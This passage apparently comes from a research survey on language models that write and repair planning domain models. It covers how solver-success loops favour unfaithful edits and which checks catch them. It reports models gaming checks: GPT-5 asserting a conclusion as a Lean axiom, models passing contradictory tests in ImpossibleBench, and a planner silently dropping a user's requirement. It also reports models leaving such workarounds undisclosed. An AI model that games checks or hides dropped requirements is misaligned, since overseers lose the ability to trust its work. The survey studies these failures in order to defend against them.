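Feedback based on the designer's model brings generated models closer to it. For GPT-5-mini, landmarks helped at least as much as complete plans, which is encouraging because a designer who cannot write PDDL could still say that every delivery must include a nurse's check. With two other language models, the differences were small or complete plans helped more.

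Feedback did not always help. On the block-stacking domain, GPT-5-mini scored 80% without feedback and between 71% and 80% with it. On a hiking domain, randomly chosen plan feedback raised the score from 75% to 90%, but plan feedback with search lowered it to 67%. This may be because searching harder for a model that runs the reference plans finds more models that are too permissive. The paper reports only the average of the two directions, which is not enough to test this explanation. Even in the best setting, 125 of the 160 runs ended with a model that disagreed with the reference on at least one sampled plan.

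LLM-DMGR, the system in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, has much less evidence of what the designer wants. It gets the names and parameters of the actions, a short English description of what each one changes, and one sample problem in English, but no reference plans or landmarks.

The system first checks each action for syntax errors and inconsistent predicates. A language model then translates the sample problem into PDDL, and two planners try to solve it. If either finds a plan, the loop ends. If not, two language-model agents each interpret one planner's output, then debate what to change. A third agent turns their conclusions into instructions for the next revision. There are at most three rounds.

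The debate may correct a misreading of the planners' output, but it adds no new information about the designer's intent. When the goal is unreachable, the paper's sample feedback recommends adding missing predicates or effects. Adding an effect usually loosens a model, as in the barcode edit. The test is also fairly weak, because a language model writes both the domain model and the sample problem's formal goal. If it misunderstands a requirement, it may leave that requirement out of both.

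On ten new problems in each of ten domains, planners found plans for 95% of the problems when LLM-DMGR used DeepSeek-v4-flash and 93% when it used GPT-5-mini. The paper also reports average coverage of at least 97% for both language models, where coverage is the share of the reference planning model's preconditions and effects that appear in the generated one.

These are good results, but neither measure would detect an added shortcut. A model that contains everything in the reference, plus the effect that lets a scan verify medicine, has 100% coverage and solves at least as many problems as the reference. The solving rate counts any plan that works in the generated model, even if it would fail in the reference.

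The two measures also give conflicting results. In the Movie domain, the generated models lacked 15% of the reference effects, yet planners solved every problem. In Barman, GPT-5-mini recovered 92% of the effects, but planners solved only a third of the problems.

Removing the whole stage that uses planner feedback lowered the average solving rate from 95% to 90% with DeepSeek and from 93% to 90% with GPT-5-mini. The paper gives coverage only for the complete system, so it is unclear whether this stage also made the planning models more faithful.

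### How stopping at the first success selects models

A loop that stops at the first accepted model tends to return whichever kind of model is easiest to get accepted. Suppose that on each attempt, a language model has a 10% chance of writing a faithful model that passes, a 10% chance of writing an unfaithful one that passes, and an 80% chance of writing one that fails. Half of the accepted models are then unfaithful. If a harder task lowers the chance of a faithful model that passes to 2%, and the chance of an unfaithful one that passes stays at 10%, five out of six accepted models are unfaithful.

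Feedback can raise or lower these chances. An error message about an undeclared object helps the language model write the intended definition. But if the error is that the goal is unreachable, the language model can remove it as easily by weakening the goal or inventing a fact as by correcting the underlying mistake.

In one test in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Qwen2.5-7B wrote up to six independent drafts of a domain model and problem file and kept the first that a planner could solve. It solved 34.8% of tasks, with faithful results in 27.1% of all tasks. When it instead revised a single draft using the planner's feedback, it solved 49.8%, with faithful results in 37.5%. Feedback therefore increased faithful results by 10.4 percentage points and unfaithful ones by 4.6. The unfaithful share of solved tasks changed little, from 22% to 25%. With GPT-4o and the same feedback, it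 was 21%.

So the loop was useful, but anyone who used its output without review would have had more unfaithful models to deal with. Training on the same signal had a worse effect. When trained with the planner's success as its only reward, Qwen2.5-7B produced unfaithful models for 35.7% of the tasks it solved. The complete system, which includes the trained judge, reduced this to 6.4%.

The selection effect is strongest when the correct model has no plan. When the nurse is off duty, no accurate model of the hospital can pass the planner's test, so the loop either gives up or accepts an inaccurate one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing an inaccurate model that passes, the loop accepts one 47% of the time with six attempts and 88% of the time with 20. Allowing more attempts improves results on benchmarks where every task is solvable, such as the one Jiang and colleagues used, but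 those benchmarks cannot measure how often the loop accepts an inaccurate model when the real task is unsolvable.

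## Requirements lost while satisfying a solver

When the nurse is off duty, a repair loop can succeed only by accepting an inaccurate model. But a language model may also give up a requirement when a faithful solution is available. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mission in which two trucks must drive to their destinations in parallel. The language model's first plan met this requirement, but the trucks would have collided. When told about the collision, the model sometimes made one truck wait until the other had arrived. The new plan was safe and executable, so it passed every check, but the trucks no longer drove in parallel as the user had asked.

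### Two trucks on crossing routes

The system plans for groups of machines, such as trucks, drones and robotic arms. It starts from fixed models of how each machine behaves, which the language model cannot change, and works as follows:

1. The language model breaks an English request into subtasks and decides which run in sequence and which in parallel. It also writes constraints on their order and timing.
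2. A program checks whether the plan contradicts these constraints. If it does, the language model revises the plan, the constraints or both.
3. The language model adds the details of each subtask and writes constraints on physical quantities, such as the distance between the trucks.
4. A control tool searches for movements that follow the plan and satisfy every constraint. If a constraint breaks, the language model gets a report of which one it was and which subtasks were running, and starts again from step 1.

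In the worked example, two trucks have to cross a 10-metre square, each from one corner to the opposite corner. They drive at 1 metre per second, must arrive within 20 seconds and must stay at least 1 metre apart. If both drive straight along the diagonals, they reach the centre at the same moment. The language model's first revision sends one truck on a 37-metre detour, which takes too long. The second revision keeps everything the user asked for by sending both trucks along the edges of the square. Each truck then drives 20 metres, and they never come closer than about 7 metres.

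Making the trucks take turns also prevents the collision and only requires changing "in parallel" to "in sequence" in the plan. The sample constraints for this mission cover the distance, the deadline and the order of driving and unloading, but none requires the trucks to drive at the same time. That requirement appears only in the structure of the plan, which the language model is revising.

A constraint could have expressed it:

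□(TaskBegin(move₁) → TaskBegin(move₂))

or in words, whenever truck 1 has started its trip, truck 2 has started too. With a matching constraint for truck 2, the program in step 2 would reject any plan in which the trucks take turns. However, the language model may revise the constraints as well, so it could respond by deleting these.

The deadline should also have helped, because two direct trips, one after the other, take about 28 seconds. Dai and colleagues do not explain how such a plan passed. The mission may have had no deadline in those runs, or the language model may have left it out of its constraints.

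They count these cases as failures because they judge each run against the original English request, using scripts and manual inspection. They don't report how often this failure occurs. With GPT-5, the control tool found a solution in 128 of 140 runs, and 123 of those solutions fulfilled the request. None of the other five involved the trucks, so the example presumably comes from a different language model or a restricted version of the system.

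Detailed feedback still makes the system much more useful. In the truck scenario, GPT-5 succeeded in 85% of runs with full reports and in 30% when told only that an error had occurred. But a collision report that leads to better routes in one run can lead the language model to drop the parallel requirement in another.

### Proofs with an extra premise

Language models have a similar opportunity when they translate English premises into logical axioms. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms match the English. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether language models exploit this gap. It defines "formalization gaming" as an unfaithful translation that makes a proof possible when a faithful one would not. The definition depends on the outcome and does not require intent to cheat.

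GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 received 303 problems, each with premises and a conclusion to judge as true, false or uncertain. In the unified setup, the language model wrote the axioms and the proof together. Some prompts left the answer open, and others told it to prove a particular answer. The most suggestive prompts added that a literal translation might not be enough. Under every prompt, the language model could report that it had no proof.

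Gaming was rare in this setup. When the prompt left the answer open, 94–98% of the true-or-false answers were correct. When the prompt specified an answer, the language models reported failure in 40–76% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5, as judge, examined 124 proofs of wrong answers and classified the translation as faithful in 95 of them. A faithful translation can lead to a wrong answer when the English is ambiguous or the dataset's label is wrong. The translation was unfaithful in 35% of the proofs from the most suggestive prompts (only 17 proofs) and in 16% of the proofs from the other prompts.

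Kim and colleagues then split the work into two stages. The language model first wrote the axioms and the statement to prove. It then received these back, with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Two of these runs were excluded because their problems were faulty. In 59 of the remaining 105, the added axioms asserted the conclusion. In most of the others, GPT-5 added common-sense facts, baseless claims or contradictory axioms from which any conclusion follows.

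A program could detect these additions by comparing the code from the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs. Its errors were mostly premises mistranslated in the first stage and carried into the second, so the comparison found nothing. Detecting these errors requires comparing the axioms with the English, and the judge missed some of them.

In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule connecting the host city to the event. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but then added the conclusion as an axiom instead of the missing rule. DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning trace included the observation that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

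GPT-5 then answered "uncertain" even though it had completed a proof, while DeepSeek-R1 answered "true", the correct label. Scoring by final answers would therefore rank DeepSeek-R1 higher, although its distortion was harder to detect.

The researchers had only told GPT-5 not to change the axioms, but a program can enforce that rule. The pipeline in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) extracts the proof from the response and attaches it to the original formal statement, so any changes the model makes to the premises are discarded. This method would not catch DeepSeek-R1's errors, because the original statement would already be wrong.

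### Mistake, trade-off or distortion

A language model may lose a requirement by mistake, for example by misreading the request or dropping part of it during a revision. It may also give up one requirement to meet another without the authority to make that trade-off. Or it may distort the task so that the check passes. The final output can look the same in all three cases.

The timing is some evidence that requirements are lost during repair. If the language model had misread the request, the requirement should be missing from the first draft, but the first plan for the trucks was parallel, as requested. GPT-5 also tended to add extra axioms after failed proofs. On problems where it added axioms in some runs but not others, runs with added axioms averaged 2.06 attempts and runs without them averaged 1.31.

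*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a stronger experiment because its coding tasks have no legitimate solution. The researchers changed the tests to contradict the written description, so a test might expect 3 when the description implies 2. They told the language models to follow the description, so code that returns 3 for exactly that input is unlikely to be an innocent mistake. GPT-5 passed the contradictory tests on 54% of a set of realistic software tasks. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average pass rate across all the models from 33% to 38%.

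When the language models could stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. On a simpler set of tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with one that told it to stop and explain any flawed tests. These are 2025 models, but the results suggest that much of the gaming came from unclear priorities and having no acceptable way to fail. The option to report failure may also partly explain why Kim and colleagues found so little gaming in their unified setup.

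Looking at what an edit achieves helps distinguish a trade-off from a distortion. Taking turns does keep the trucks apart, whereas asserting a conclusion does not prove it, so the truck case looks more like an unauthorised trade-off or a forgotten requirement than a distortion. Dai and colleagues call the change unintentional, but a safe plan alone cannot establish that. Researchers could ask the language model to list the user's requirements after each revision. "In parallel" would probably be missing from the list if the model had forgotten it, but could still appear if the model had traded it away.

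The trade-off was also unnecessary, since the routes along the edges met every requirement. In other cases the requirements do conflict, and somebody has to choose between them. *ORPilot* (2026), which describes a tool that writes optimisation models, proposes a classifier to separate these cases from modelling errors. The system would try again after a modelling error, but if requirements conflict, it would stop and tell the user which ones.

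Some systems are designed to compromise on requirements to find a plan. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026), a language model chooses whether to relax a drone's spatial or timing requirements, while the safety constraints stay fixed. The robot planner in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) goes further and revises the goal when it cannot find a plan that follows its safety rules.

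Designers allow these systems to relax requirements, but the systems may still relax the wrong ones. *AWARE-US* (2026) tested several ways for a language model to infer which of a car buyer's wishes matters least when no car satisfies them all. The method that best followed users' preferences matched them 48% of the time, and the one that most often relaxed a correct requirement did so 56% of the time. This supports the view in *U-Define* (2026) that users, not the system, should decide which constraints are strict.

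### What the user finds out

A user who learns that a requirement was lost can still reject the plan, but learning this depends partly on whether the language model reports the solver's result correctly. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) gave five small open-weight models a solver's verified verdict on a logical formula and asked them to report the conclusion. Under neutral conditions, four always reported it correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. Misleading text planted in the input caused far more errors, so Huang and Deng recommend having a program print the conclusion directly.

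However, a language model could have accurately reported the solver's result without exposing the problem with the trucks. The solver had found a safe way to carry out the revised plan, but the user also needs to know that this plan differs from the request.

Language models vary in whether they tell the user when requirements conflict. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user. When requirements conflicted, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered an alternative, though some of the smaller ones did not. Qwen and especially Google models more often changed or violated a requirement without making this clear. In an example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received a contradictory travel request, picked a cabin class and completed the booking without mentioning the contradiction.

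Asking a language model for a report can lead it to disclose a workaround it would otherwise not mention. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) studied 55 cases in which Claude models passed an impossible coding task by writing a special exception for the faulty test. When asked for a final report, the models disclosed the exception in all 55 cases. Without being asked, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 disclosed it in none of their 52 cases, mostly because they wrote no visible text. Silence is therefore weak evidence of concealment. A repair system could at least ask the language model which requirements its edits had changed, though the answer would not reveal a requirement that the language model had misread or forgotten.

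### How far this applies to domain models

None of these studies had a language model repair a planning model's actions, so their rates may not apply to such repairs. Dai and colleagues kept the models of the machines fixed, and each revision affected only one mission, whereas edits to a domain model can affect later tasks.

The loss of the trucks' requirement closely parallels the hospital example, where only the structure of the domain model ensured that a nurse did the verifying.

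In logic, the error of asserting a conclusion as an axiom is like adding the goal to the initial state, as in the repair that put a ready-made cocktail in the glass. Translating "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics" is more like letting a barcode scan count as verification, because both merge two things the original kept separate.

But the comparison that revealed GPT-5's added axioms would be less useful for domain models. In the experiment, GPT-5 had no legitimate reason to add anything except a proof. A repair is supposed to change the file, so comparing the versions doesn't show which edits are unfaithful.

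*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the problem extends across formal languages. The paper tests repair on logic problems, constraint models and PDDL problem files. Feedback from solver errors alone barely changed accuracy from the first drafts on the logic and PDDL tasks, because nearly all the incorrect files ran without an error.

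When the language models reviewed their own work, they broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct. Among the PDDL files, they broke 254 and fixed 159. Vaccarino and colleagues reduced the overall breakage rate to 1.3% by using fixed diagnostic rules and accepting an edit only if it reduced the number of detected faults. Even so, they identify omitted requirements as the main blind spot.

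Researchers could test domain-model repair more directly by adapting *ImpossibleBench*. They could give a repair system an accurate hospital model in which the nurse is off duty, and tell it that only a nurse may verify medicine. If the system then edited the actions so that the solver found a plan, the edit would be unfaithful. Running the test with and without the option to report that the model is correct would show how much the prompt contributes to unfaithful edits. Asking for a report after each edit would show how often the system tells the user which requirements it dropped.

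## How the cases compare and which checks catch an unfaithful repair

The table compares the main repair systems, which differ in what triggers an edit, what the edit may change and what happens to it afterwards. It includes the hybrid planner that closed the fridge, which Bachner and Gamliel (2025) describe in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*.

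| System | What triggers a repair | What it may edit | Test for accepting the edit | How long the edit lasts | Who sees it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COWP, Ding and colleagues | an action seems unsuitable, or there is no plan | preconditions, usable objects, initial facts | a plan exists | at least the current task | nobody |
| LASP, Chen and colleagues | an action fails | preconditions, properties, objects | the robot reaches the goal | unclear | nobody |
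| Hybrid planner, Bachner and Gamliel | no plan, or a plan that lacks common sense | actions and preconditions, or the stored plan | none before storage | permanent for the same initial state and goal | nobody |
| Initial-state repair, Caglar and colleagues | no plan, or a given plan fails | initial facts | none for the language model alone; a plan exists when a search program helps | one task | nobody |
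| Symbolic tool, Lin and colleagues | a test plan gives the wrong result | preconditions and effects | every test plan comes out right | until someone edits the model again | the designer |
| LLM-DMGR | no plan for a sample problem | the whole domain model | the sample problem has a plan | all later tasks in the domain | nobody |
| Problem-file loop, Rosa and colleagues | any check fails | initial facts, goal, quantity to minimise | a planner, VAL and a language-model critic accept | one task | nobody |
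| Truck planner, Dai and colleagues | the plan breaks a constraint | the plan and its constraints | a control tool finds safe movements | one mission | nobody |

Most of these tests check only whether something works, so a shortcut that works will pass. The symbolic tool is the only system in the table that also tests plans that must fail, and the only one meant to show its edits to a designer. Rosa and colleagues' critic was supposed to compare each file with the request, but it was unreliable.

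The hybrid planner tests its domain repairs too late, because its algorithm stores each repair before the planner has tried it. If a repair doesn't produce a plan, the algorithm retrieves the same repair on the next attempt at that task instead of requesting a new one from the language model.

The clearest example of a lost requirement, the trucks that took turns, comes from a system whose edits last for one mission. Two systems in the table, the hybrid planner and LLM-DMGR, clearly keep edits that nobody has seen beforehand, but there is little evidence about whether those edits are faithful. Bachner and Gamliel report only demonstrations of the hybrid planner, and an added shortcut would not show up in LLM-DMGR's scores. Silent objective drift requires an unfaithful edit that persists without review. None of these experiments tested that combination or followed one domain model through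 a long series of repairs, and none of the papers describes an incident with a deployed robot. The nearest measurement is by Li and colleagues, who found that their robot's learned predicates became less accurate as it acquired new skills.

Researchers could measure drift by carrying the repaired model through perhaps 50 tasks and counting, after each repair, how many of the planner's chosen plans are invalid under the reference model. Until someone does this, the best way to compare checks is to try them on an example. The hospital barcode edit is a hard example because it lets a scan count as the nurse's verification while leaving the goal unchanged and every plan valid.

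### People correcting the domain model

The most direct check is for someone who knows the domain to read the model. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) made this possible for people who don't know PDDL. GPT-4 wrote 41 actions for a household robot, a delivery company and a tyre-changing task, and described each new predicate in English. The system used these descriptions to translate the actions for the user, who could reply, for example, that the robot can no longer pick up an item after mashing it. GPT-4 then turned the reply into an edit.

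Graduate students with PDDL expertise found 59 errors in GPT-4's models. Three were syntax errors and the other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions. GPT-4 corrected all of them, but the factual errors took 59 messages. The user had to repeat one correction, and GPT-4 twice introduced a new error. With the corrected models, a classical planner found valid plans for 95% of household tasks and all delivery tasks.

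This is good evidence that a language model can correct an error once somebody has spotted it. It is much weaker evidence on whether ordinary users would spot one, because the people who found the errors in the study could read PDDL. The corrected household model still allowed some strange plans, such as putting an unused knife on a toaster.

Translated into English, the barcode edit might read "after a scan, the medicine is verified", which a busy pharmacist could easily accept. If the description of "verified" said that a nurse has checked the medicine, the translation would instead read "after a scan, a nurse has checked the medicine", which is obviously wrong. Precise descriptions therefore make unfaithful edits easier to notice, provided the repair system cannot rewrite the descriptions too.

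In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose a system in which a language model suggests plans and a set of critics tests them. Exact critics, such as VAL, check correctness, and all of them must approve a plan. Other critics judge matters such as style and may themselves be language models. People take part once per domain, when an expert signs off on the domain model, and once per problem, when the user fills in missing details of the request. They do not review every draft, because that would take too long and their hints could lead the language model to the answer.

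The claim in the paper's title is out of date, since frontier language models now compete with the best classical planners. The argument for outside approval still holds, because even an excellent planner can follow a bad domain model.

But VAL checks plans against the domain model, so a language model that can edit the domain model can change the standard its own plans have to meet. After the barcode edit, VAL would accept a plan that scans the medicine and delivers it. The expert approved only the version they read, which suggests that an expert should review the domain model after each change rather than "once per domain".

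### Test plans rerun after every edit

A program can rerun a collection of positive and negative test plans after each edit. Suppose the hospital has one positive plan, in which a nurse verifies the medicine and the robot carries it, and one negative plan, in which the robot carries medicine that nothing has verified. Both still give the right result after the barcode edit. To catch the edit, the collection needs a negative plan in which the robot scans the medicine and then tries to carry it, and somebody would have to think of that plan in advance.

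The repair can supply the missing test. When loosening the model makes a task solvable, the planner has found a plan that the old model did not allow. The system can show this plan to a person and, if the person rejects it, save it as a negative test. The test would catch any later repair that allows the same plan, but it might miss one that allows only a version with an extra step.

Bercher and colleagues describe a method by Sreedharan and Katz that builds such a record automatically. It tries plans in a simulator and changes the model when one fails, and each change must agree with all the failures and successes so far. But a simulator can only test whether the robot can scan and deliver the package, so it would record the barcode plan as a success unless its designers had built in the rule about nurses.

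Tests can also block faithful repairs. When the hospital adds the rule that corridors must be dry, an old positive plan will fail if its initial state doesn't specify that the corridor is dry. Somebody then has to correct the test, but a system that treats its tests as fixed would reject the repair.

### Proving a safety property

A proof can cover every relevant plan for a task, including plans nobody has thought of. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) uses a model checker, a program that searches possible sequences of actions for one that breaks a stated rule.

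Model checkers often report violations that no planner would commit. In one example, the rule is that a microwave must never enter an error state. The checker finds that starting the oven with the door open causes an error. But this doesn't heat anything, so a planner whose goal is to heat food would close the door first. Designers who respond to false alarms like this may restrict the model unnecessarily and block useful plans.

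Shrinah and Eder therefore count a sequence as a violation only if it breaks the rule, reaches the goal and contains no superfluous actions. If p is the rule and g is the goal, they ask the checker to test

¬(◇¬p ∧ ◇g)

where ◇ means "at some point". In words, no sequence both breaks the rule and reaches the goal. They also make every sequence stop when it reaches the goal, because a planner would stop there.

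For the hospital, the rule could be

□(delivered(m) → nurse-checked(m))

or in words, medicine is never in the delivered state unless a nurse has checked it. "Nurse-checked" would be a separate fact that only the nurse's action can make true. The original model satisfies this rule. After the barcode edit, the checker would find the plan that scans the medicine and delivers it. Nobody would have had to anticipate barcode scans, and the same rule would catch a repair that accepted a photograph or a phone call instead.

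The rule has to require the nurse's check specifically, because the barcode edit would satisfy a rule that required only "verified" medicine. The repair system also must not be able to edit the rule or add "nurse-checked" to other actions.

Each proof covers only one initial state and one goal, so the hospital would need to run the checker again for each new kind of delivery. The method also assumes that the planner never adds unnecessary steps. The hybrid planner's extra step of closing the fridge is unnecessary for the formal goal, so such a proof would not cover what happens when a language model adds steps to a finished plan.

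### Comparison with a demonstration

People can often show how to do a task more easily than they can write rules for it. In *PDDL-ART*, Kamale and Berenson (2026) give a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, one recorded demonstration, a short description of the task and a list of action names. The vision-language model writes a domain model and a problem file, which then go through these checks:

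1. VAL checks the syntax and a planner looks for a plan. An empty plan counts as an error, because it means that the goal was already true at the start.
2. The vision-language model compares the initial state with the first image, and the plan with the description.
3. A simulated robot carries out the plan. For each action, the system finds the most similar movement in the demonstration and compares whether the action's preconditions and effects hold in both.

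If a check finds a mismatch, the vision-language model revises the files. Kamale and Berenson tested the system on four engine-maintenance tasks and two kitchen tasks, with ten runs of each. They counted a plan as aligned if it matched the demonstrated task. The table shows the results with GPT-5.5.

| Stage | All tasks: plan found | All tasks: aligned | Oil change: plan found | Oil change: aligned |
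|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 82% | 55% | 50% | 0% |
| After checks 1 and 2 | 97% | 77% | 90% | 30% |
| After all checks | 95% | 93% | 90% | 90% |

After the first two checks, a fifth of the runs had a plan that did not match the demonstration. The third check removed almost all of these. It was needed for the oil change, for example, because the oil cap is closed both before and after the task, so a goal that only requires a closed cap allows the robot to do nothing. The model needs an extra predicate to record that the robot has opened the cap.

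The corrections can also make the model worse. In the harder kitchen task, the share of runs with a plan fell from 100% to 90% after the third check. Kamale and Berenson warn that errors in reading the images may corrupt parts of the model that were correct. Their algorithm also returns the files without retesting them after the final correction.

If the hospital's description mentioned the nurse, the second check would probably flag a plan without a nurse. The third check is less promising, because a package looks the same before and after a nurse approves it. For facts that a camera cannot see, the vision-language model can look up the last recorded value, but after the barcode edit that record might list the scanned medicine as verified.

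A demonstration also does not show which of its details matter. If the person in the recording used corridor A, a plan that uses corridor B differs from the demonstration, and so does a plan that skips the nurse. Someone has to know that only skipping the nurse is a problem.

### Locking parts of the model

A repair system can also forbid certain edits. The repair prompt in *PDDLCoder* includes a weak restriction of this kind: the language model may change either the domain model or the problem file, but not both at once. The goal is in the problem file, so a repair to the domain model doesn't change it, but the restriction would still allow the barcode edit.

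Locking the carry action and the nurse's action would not stop this edit either, because it only adds an effect to the scan action. The lock has to apply to the "verified" fact, so that only the nurse's action can make it true. A program can enforce this by rejecting any repair that adds "verified" to another action's effects or to the initial state.

A repair system may find other ways around the lock. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a planning system with many specialised language-model agents, one of which looks for missing initial facts by working backwards from the preconditions of actions. In the hospital, it would trace the failed delivery to the missing fact that a nurse is on duty. If it added that fact, the planner would find a plan that relies on an absent nurse. The agent's instructions tell it to add only facts that must be true according to the specification, but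 it could misjudge what the specification implies. A program that accepted "on duty" only from the staff rota would be more reliable.

Another agent in the same system replaces narrow types with broader ones where it considers this correct. If it changed the verifier's type from "nurse" to "staff", a cleaner could verify the medicine. The same action would still be the only one that makes medicine verified, so the lock also needs to cover who can perform it.

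A locked part may be wrong. If the hospital later allows pharmacists to verify medicine, the lock will block a faithful repair until someone changes it. A system with locks must also be able to report that no acceptable plan exists. When a problem may be unsolvable, Huang and colleagues instead prompt the language model to set a "tangible subgoal" or work out what is missing, and to return only the revised files. A subgoal is sensible in their experiments, where an agent has to explore an unfamiliar building, but in the hospital the same instruction could lead a language model to replace "verified and delivered" with "delivered" without explanation.

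### Edits that expire

None of the systems compared sets an expiry date for its edits. Bachner and Gamliel present permanent edits as an advantage, because the hybrid planner doesn't have to query the language model about the same problem twice.

Expiry would limit the number of unchecked deliveries, though it would not prevent the first. Suppose the hospital makes 40 deliveries a day and nobody notices the barcode edit for 30 days. A permanent edit would affect up to 1,200 deliveries, while one that expired with the task would affect one, plus any later deliveries for which the system repeated the repair.

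Those repeated repairs limit the benefit of expiry. Suppose 20 deliveries need an exception because no nurse is available, and each new repair has a 5% chance of being unfaithful. If each delivery gets a new repair, the expected number of bad deliveries is one. The expected number is also one with a single permanent repair, because there is a 5% chance that all 20 go wrong. Expiry helps mainly by protecting the other deliveries, when a nurse is available.

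Restrictions should not expire automatically. When an added precondition disappears, the plans it ruled out become available again, so the robot would return to the wet corridor and slip. A sensible policy would let only edits that loosen the model expire, unless somebody approves them.

### Questions to the user

A person can say whether the hospital accepts a scan in place of a nurse, which formal checks leave open, but the system still has to choose what to ask. Bercher and colleagues describe RADAR, a decision-support system that compares the user's model of a task with the planner's. It looks for changes to the user's model that would make the planner's plan the best one, and shows them to the user as an explanation. The user can then override parts of the planner's model. But the user may be the one who is wrong, so the explanation sometimes starts a discussion.

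This approach suits the barcode edit well if the user's model is the last version that a pharmacist reviewed. Suppose both corridors are dry, a nurse is on duty and the planner proposes to scan the medicine and use corridor A. That plan is invalid in the reviewed version. Adding the rule that a scan verifies medicine is enough to make it the best plan, so the explanation would contain only the unfaithful edit. The pharmacist would not have to read the other edits made since the last review.

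The wording of the question still matters. A pharmacist might agree to a scan for one urgent delivery but not as a permanent replacement for the nurse. The system therefore needs to ask about the rule it will store, including whether the rule will apply when a nurse is available. It also needs to ask someone with the authority to decide, because a patient waiting for painkillers would probably approve any rule that speeds up the delivery.

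### Who should have the final say

Kambhampati and colleagues want language models to make proposals and something more reliable to approve them. Their position is strong for changes to a domain model, because the planner's guarantees depend on the model and a mistake can affect tasks that nobody is watching.

Ding and colleagues raise another serious objection, which is that relying on people would make robots less autonomous and less widely useful. If a robot finds a problem at three in the morning and has to wait for the designer, the patient may not get the medicine in time. Frequent requests could also make approval less meaningful, because someone who has accepted 50 harmless edits will probably read the next one less carefully.

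The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Kambhampati and colleagues also think people should stay out of the planning loop. A robot like COWP's could query a language model hundreds of times a day but need a person's approval for only a few lasting changes.

Formal tests could reduce the number further, but they cannot give final approval for every edit. Kambhampati and colleagues compare their critics to the reviewers of a NASA mission plan, each of whom can at best certify "no objection" from their own point of view. Similarly, passing VAL shows that a repair's plan follows the model, but not whether the hospital wanted the model to change.

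### Reviewing edits by type

A compromise is to apply restricting edits automatically and send loosening edits and goal edits to a person. A program could sort them as follows:

| Edit | What happens |
|---|---|
| Add a precondition or narrow a type | apply |
| Remove a precondition or widen a type | review |
| Add an action or an object | review |
| Change an effect | review |
| Add an initial fact | apply if a trusted record or sensor supports it, otherwise review |
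| Add, remove or reweight a goal | review |
| Store a plan that a language model has rewritten | review |

All changes to effects go to review because, in a model with negative preconditions, any such change could allow new plans. Under this rule, the robot could start avoiding wet corridors immediately, but it would have to ask before treating a scan as verification.

LASP's experiments give a rough idea of how often such a system would interrupt people. In six of the nine damaged versions, Chen and colleagues had also removed an object that the repaired plan needed, such as a cup or a glove, and adding it back would require review. The other three needed only a new precondition. The rule would therefore have caused an interruption in two-thirds of these cases, which is a lot for a household robot. The owner could reduce the interruptions by approving some substitutions in advance, such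 as any clean container from a particular cupboard.

The rule also has a gap, because a restriction can remove every good plan and leave a bad one.

Suppose the hospital robot can also travel through the public lobby, and the designer forgot to forbid this for medicine. A delivery takes 7 units of time through corridor A, 8 through corridor B and 11 through the lobby, so the planner never chooses the lobby. Then the repair system adds the faithful rule that corridors must be dry. One day both corridors are wet, and the robot takes the medicine through the lobby. The only edit was a restriction, so it went through without review.

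To close this gap, the system has to check the chosen plan as well as the edit. If a restriction leads the planner to a route, object or action that no approved plan has used, the robot should ask before carrying out the plan. Here it would ask whether it may take medicine through the lobby. The designer could then correct the original omission, which a review of the edit alone would probably not have revealed.

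If a spurious restriction leaves the planner without a plan and the system proposes a loosening edit, the reviewer might approve that edit without realising that an earlier automatic edit caused the problem. The system should therefore first check whether undoing one of its own restrictions would restore a plan, and show the reviewer that option. If every edit since the last review has been a restriction, undoing one cannot allow any plan that the reviewed model ruled out. Undoing a restriction may bring back the original failure, such as the robot slipping, so the reviewer also needs to know why the system added it.
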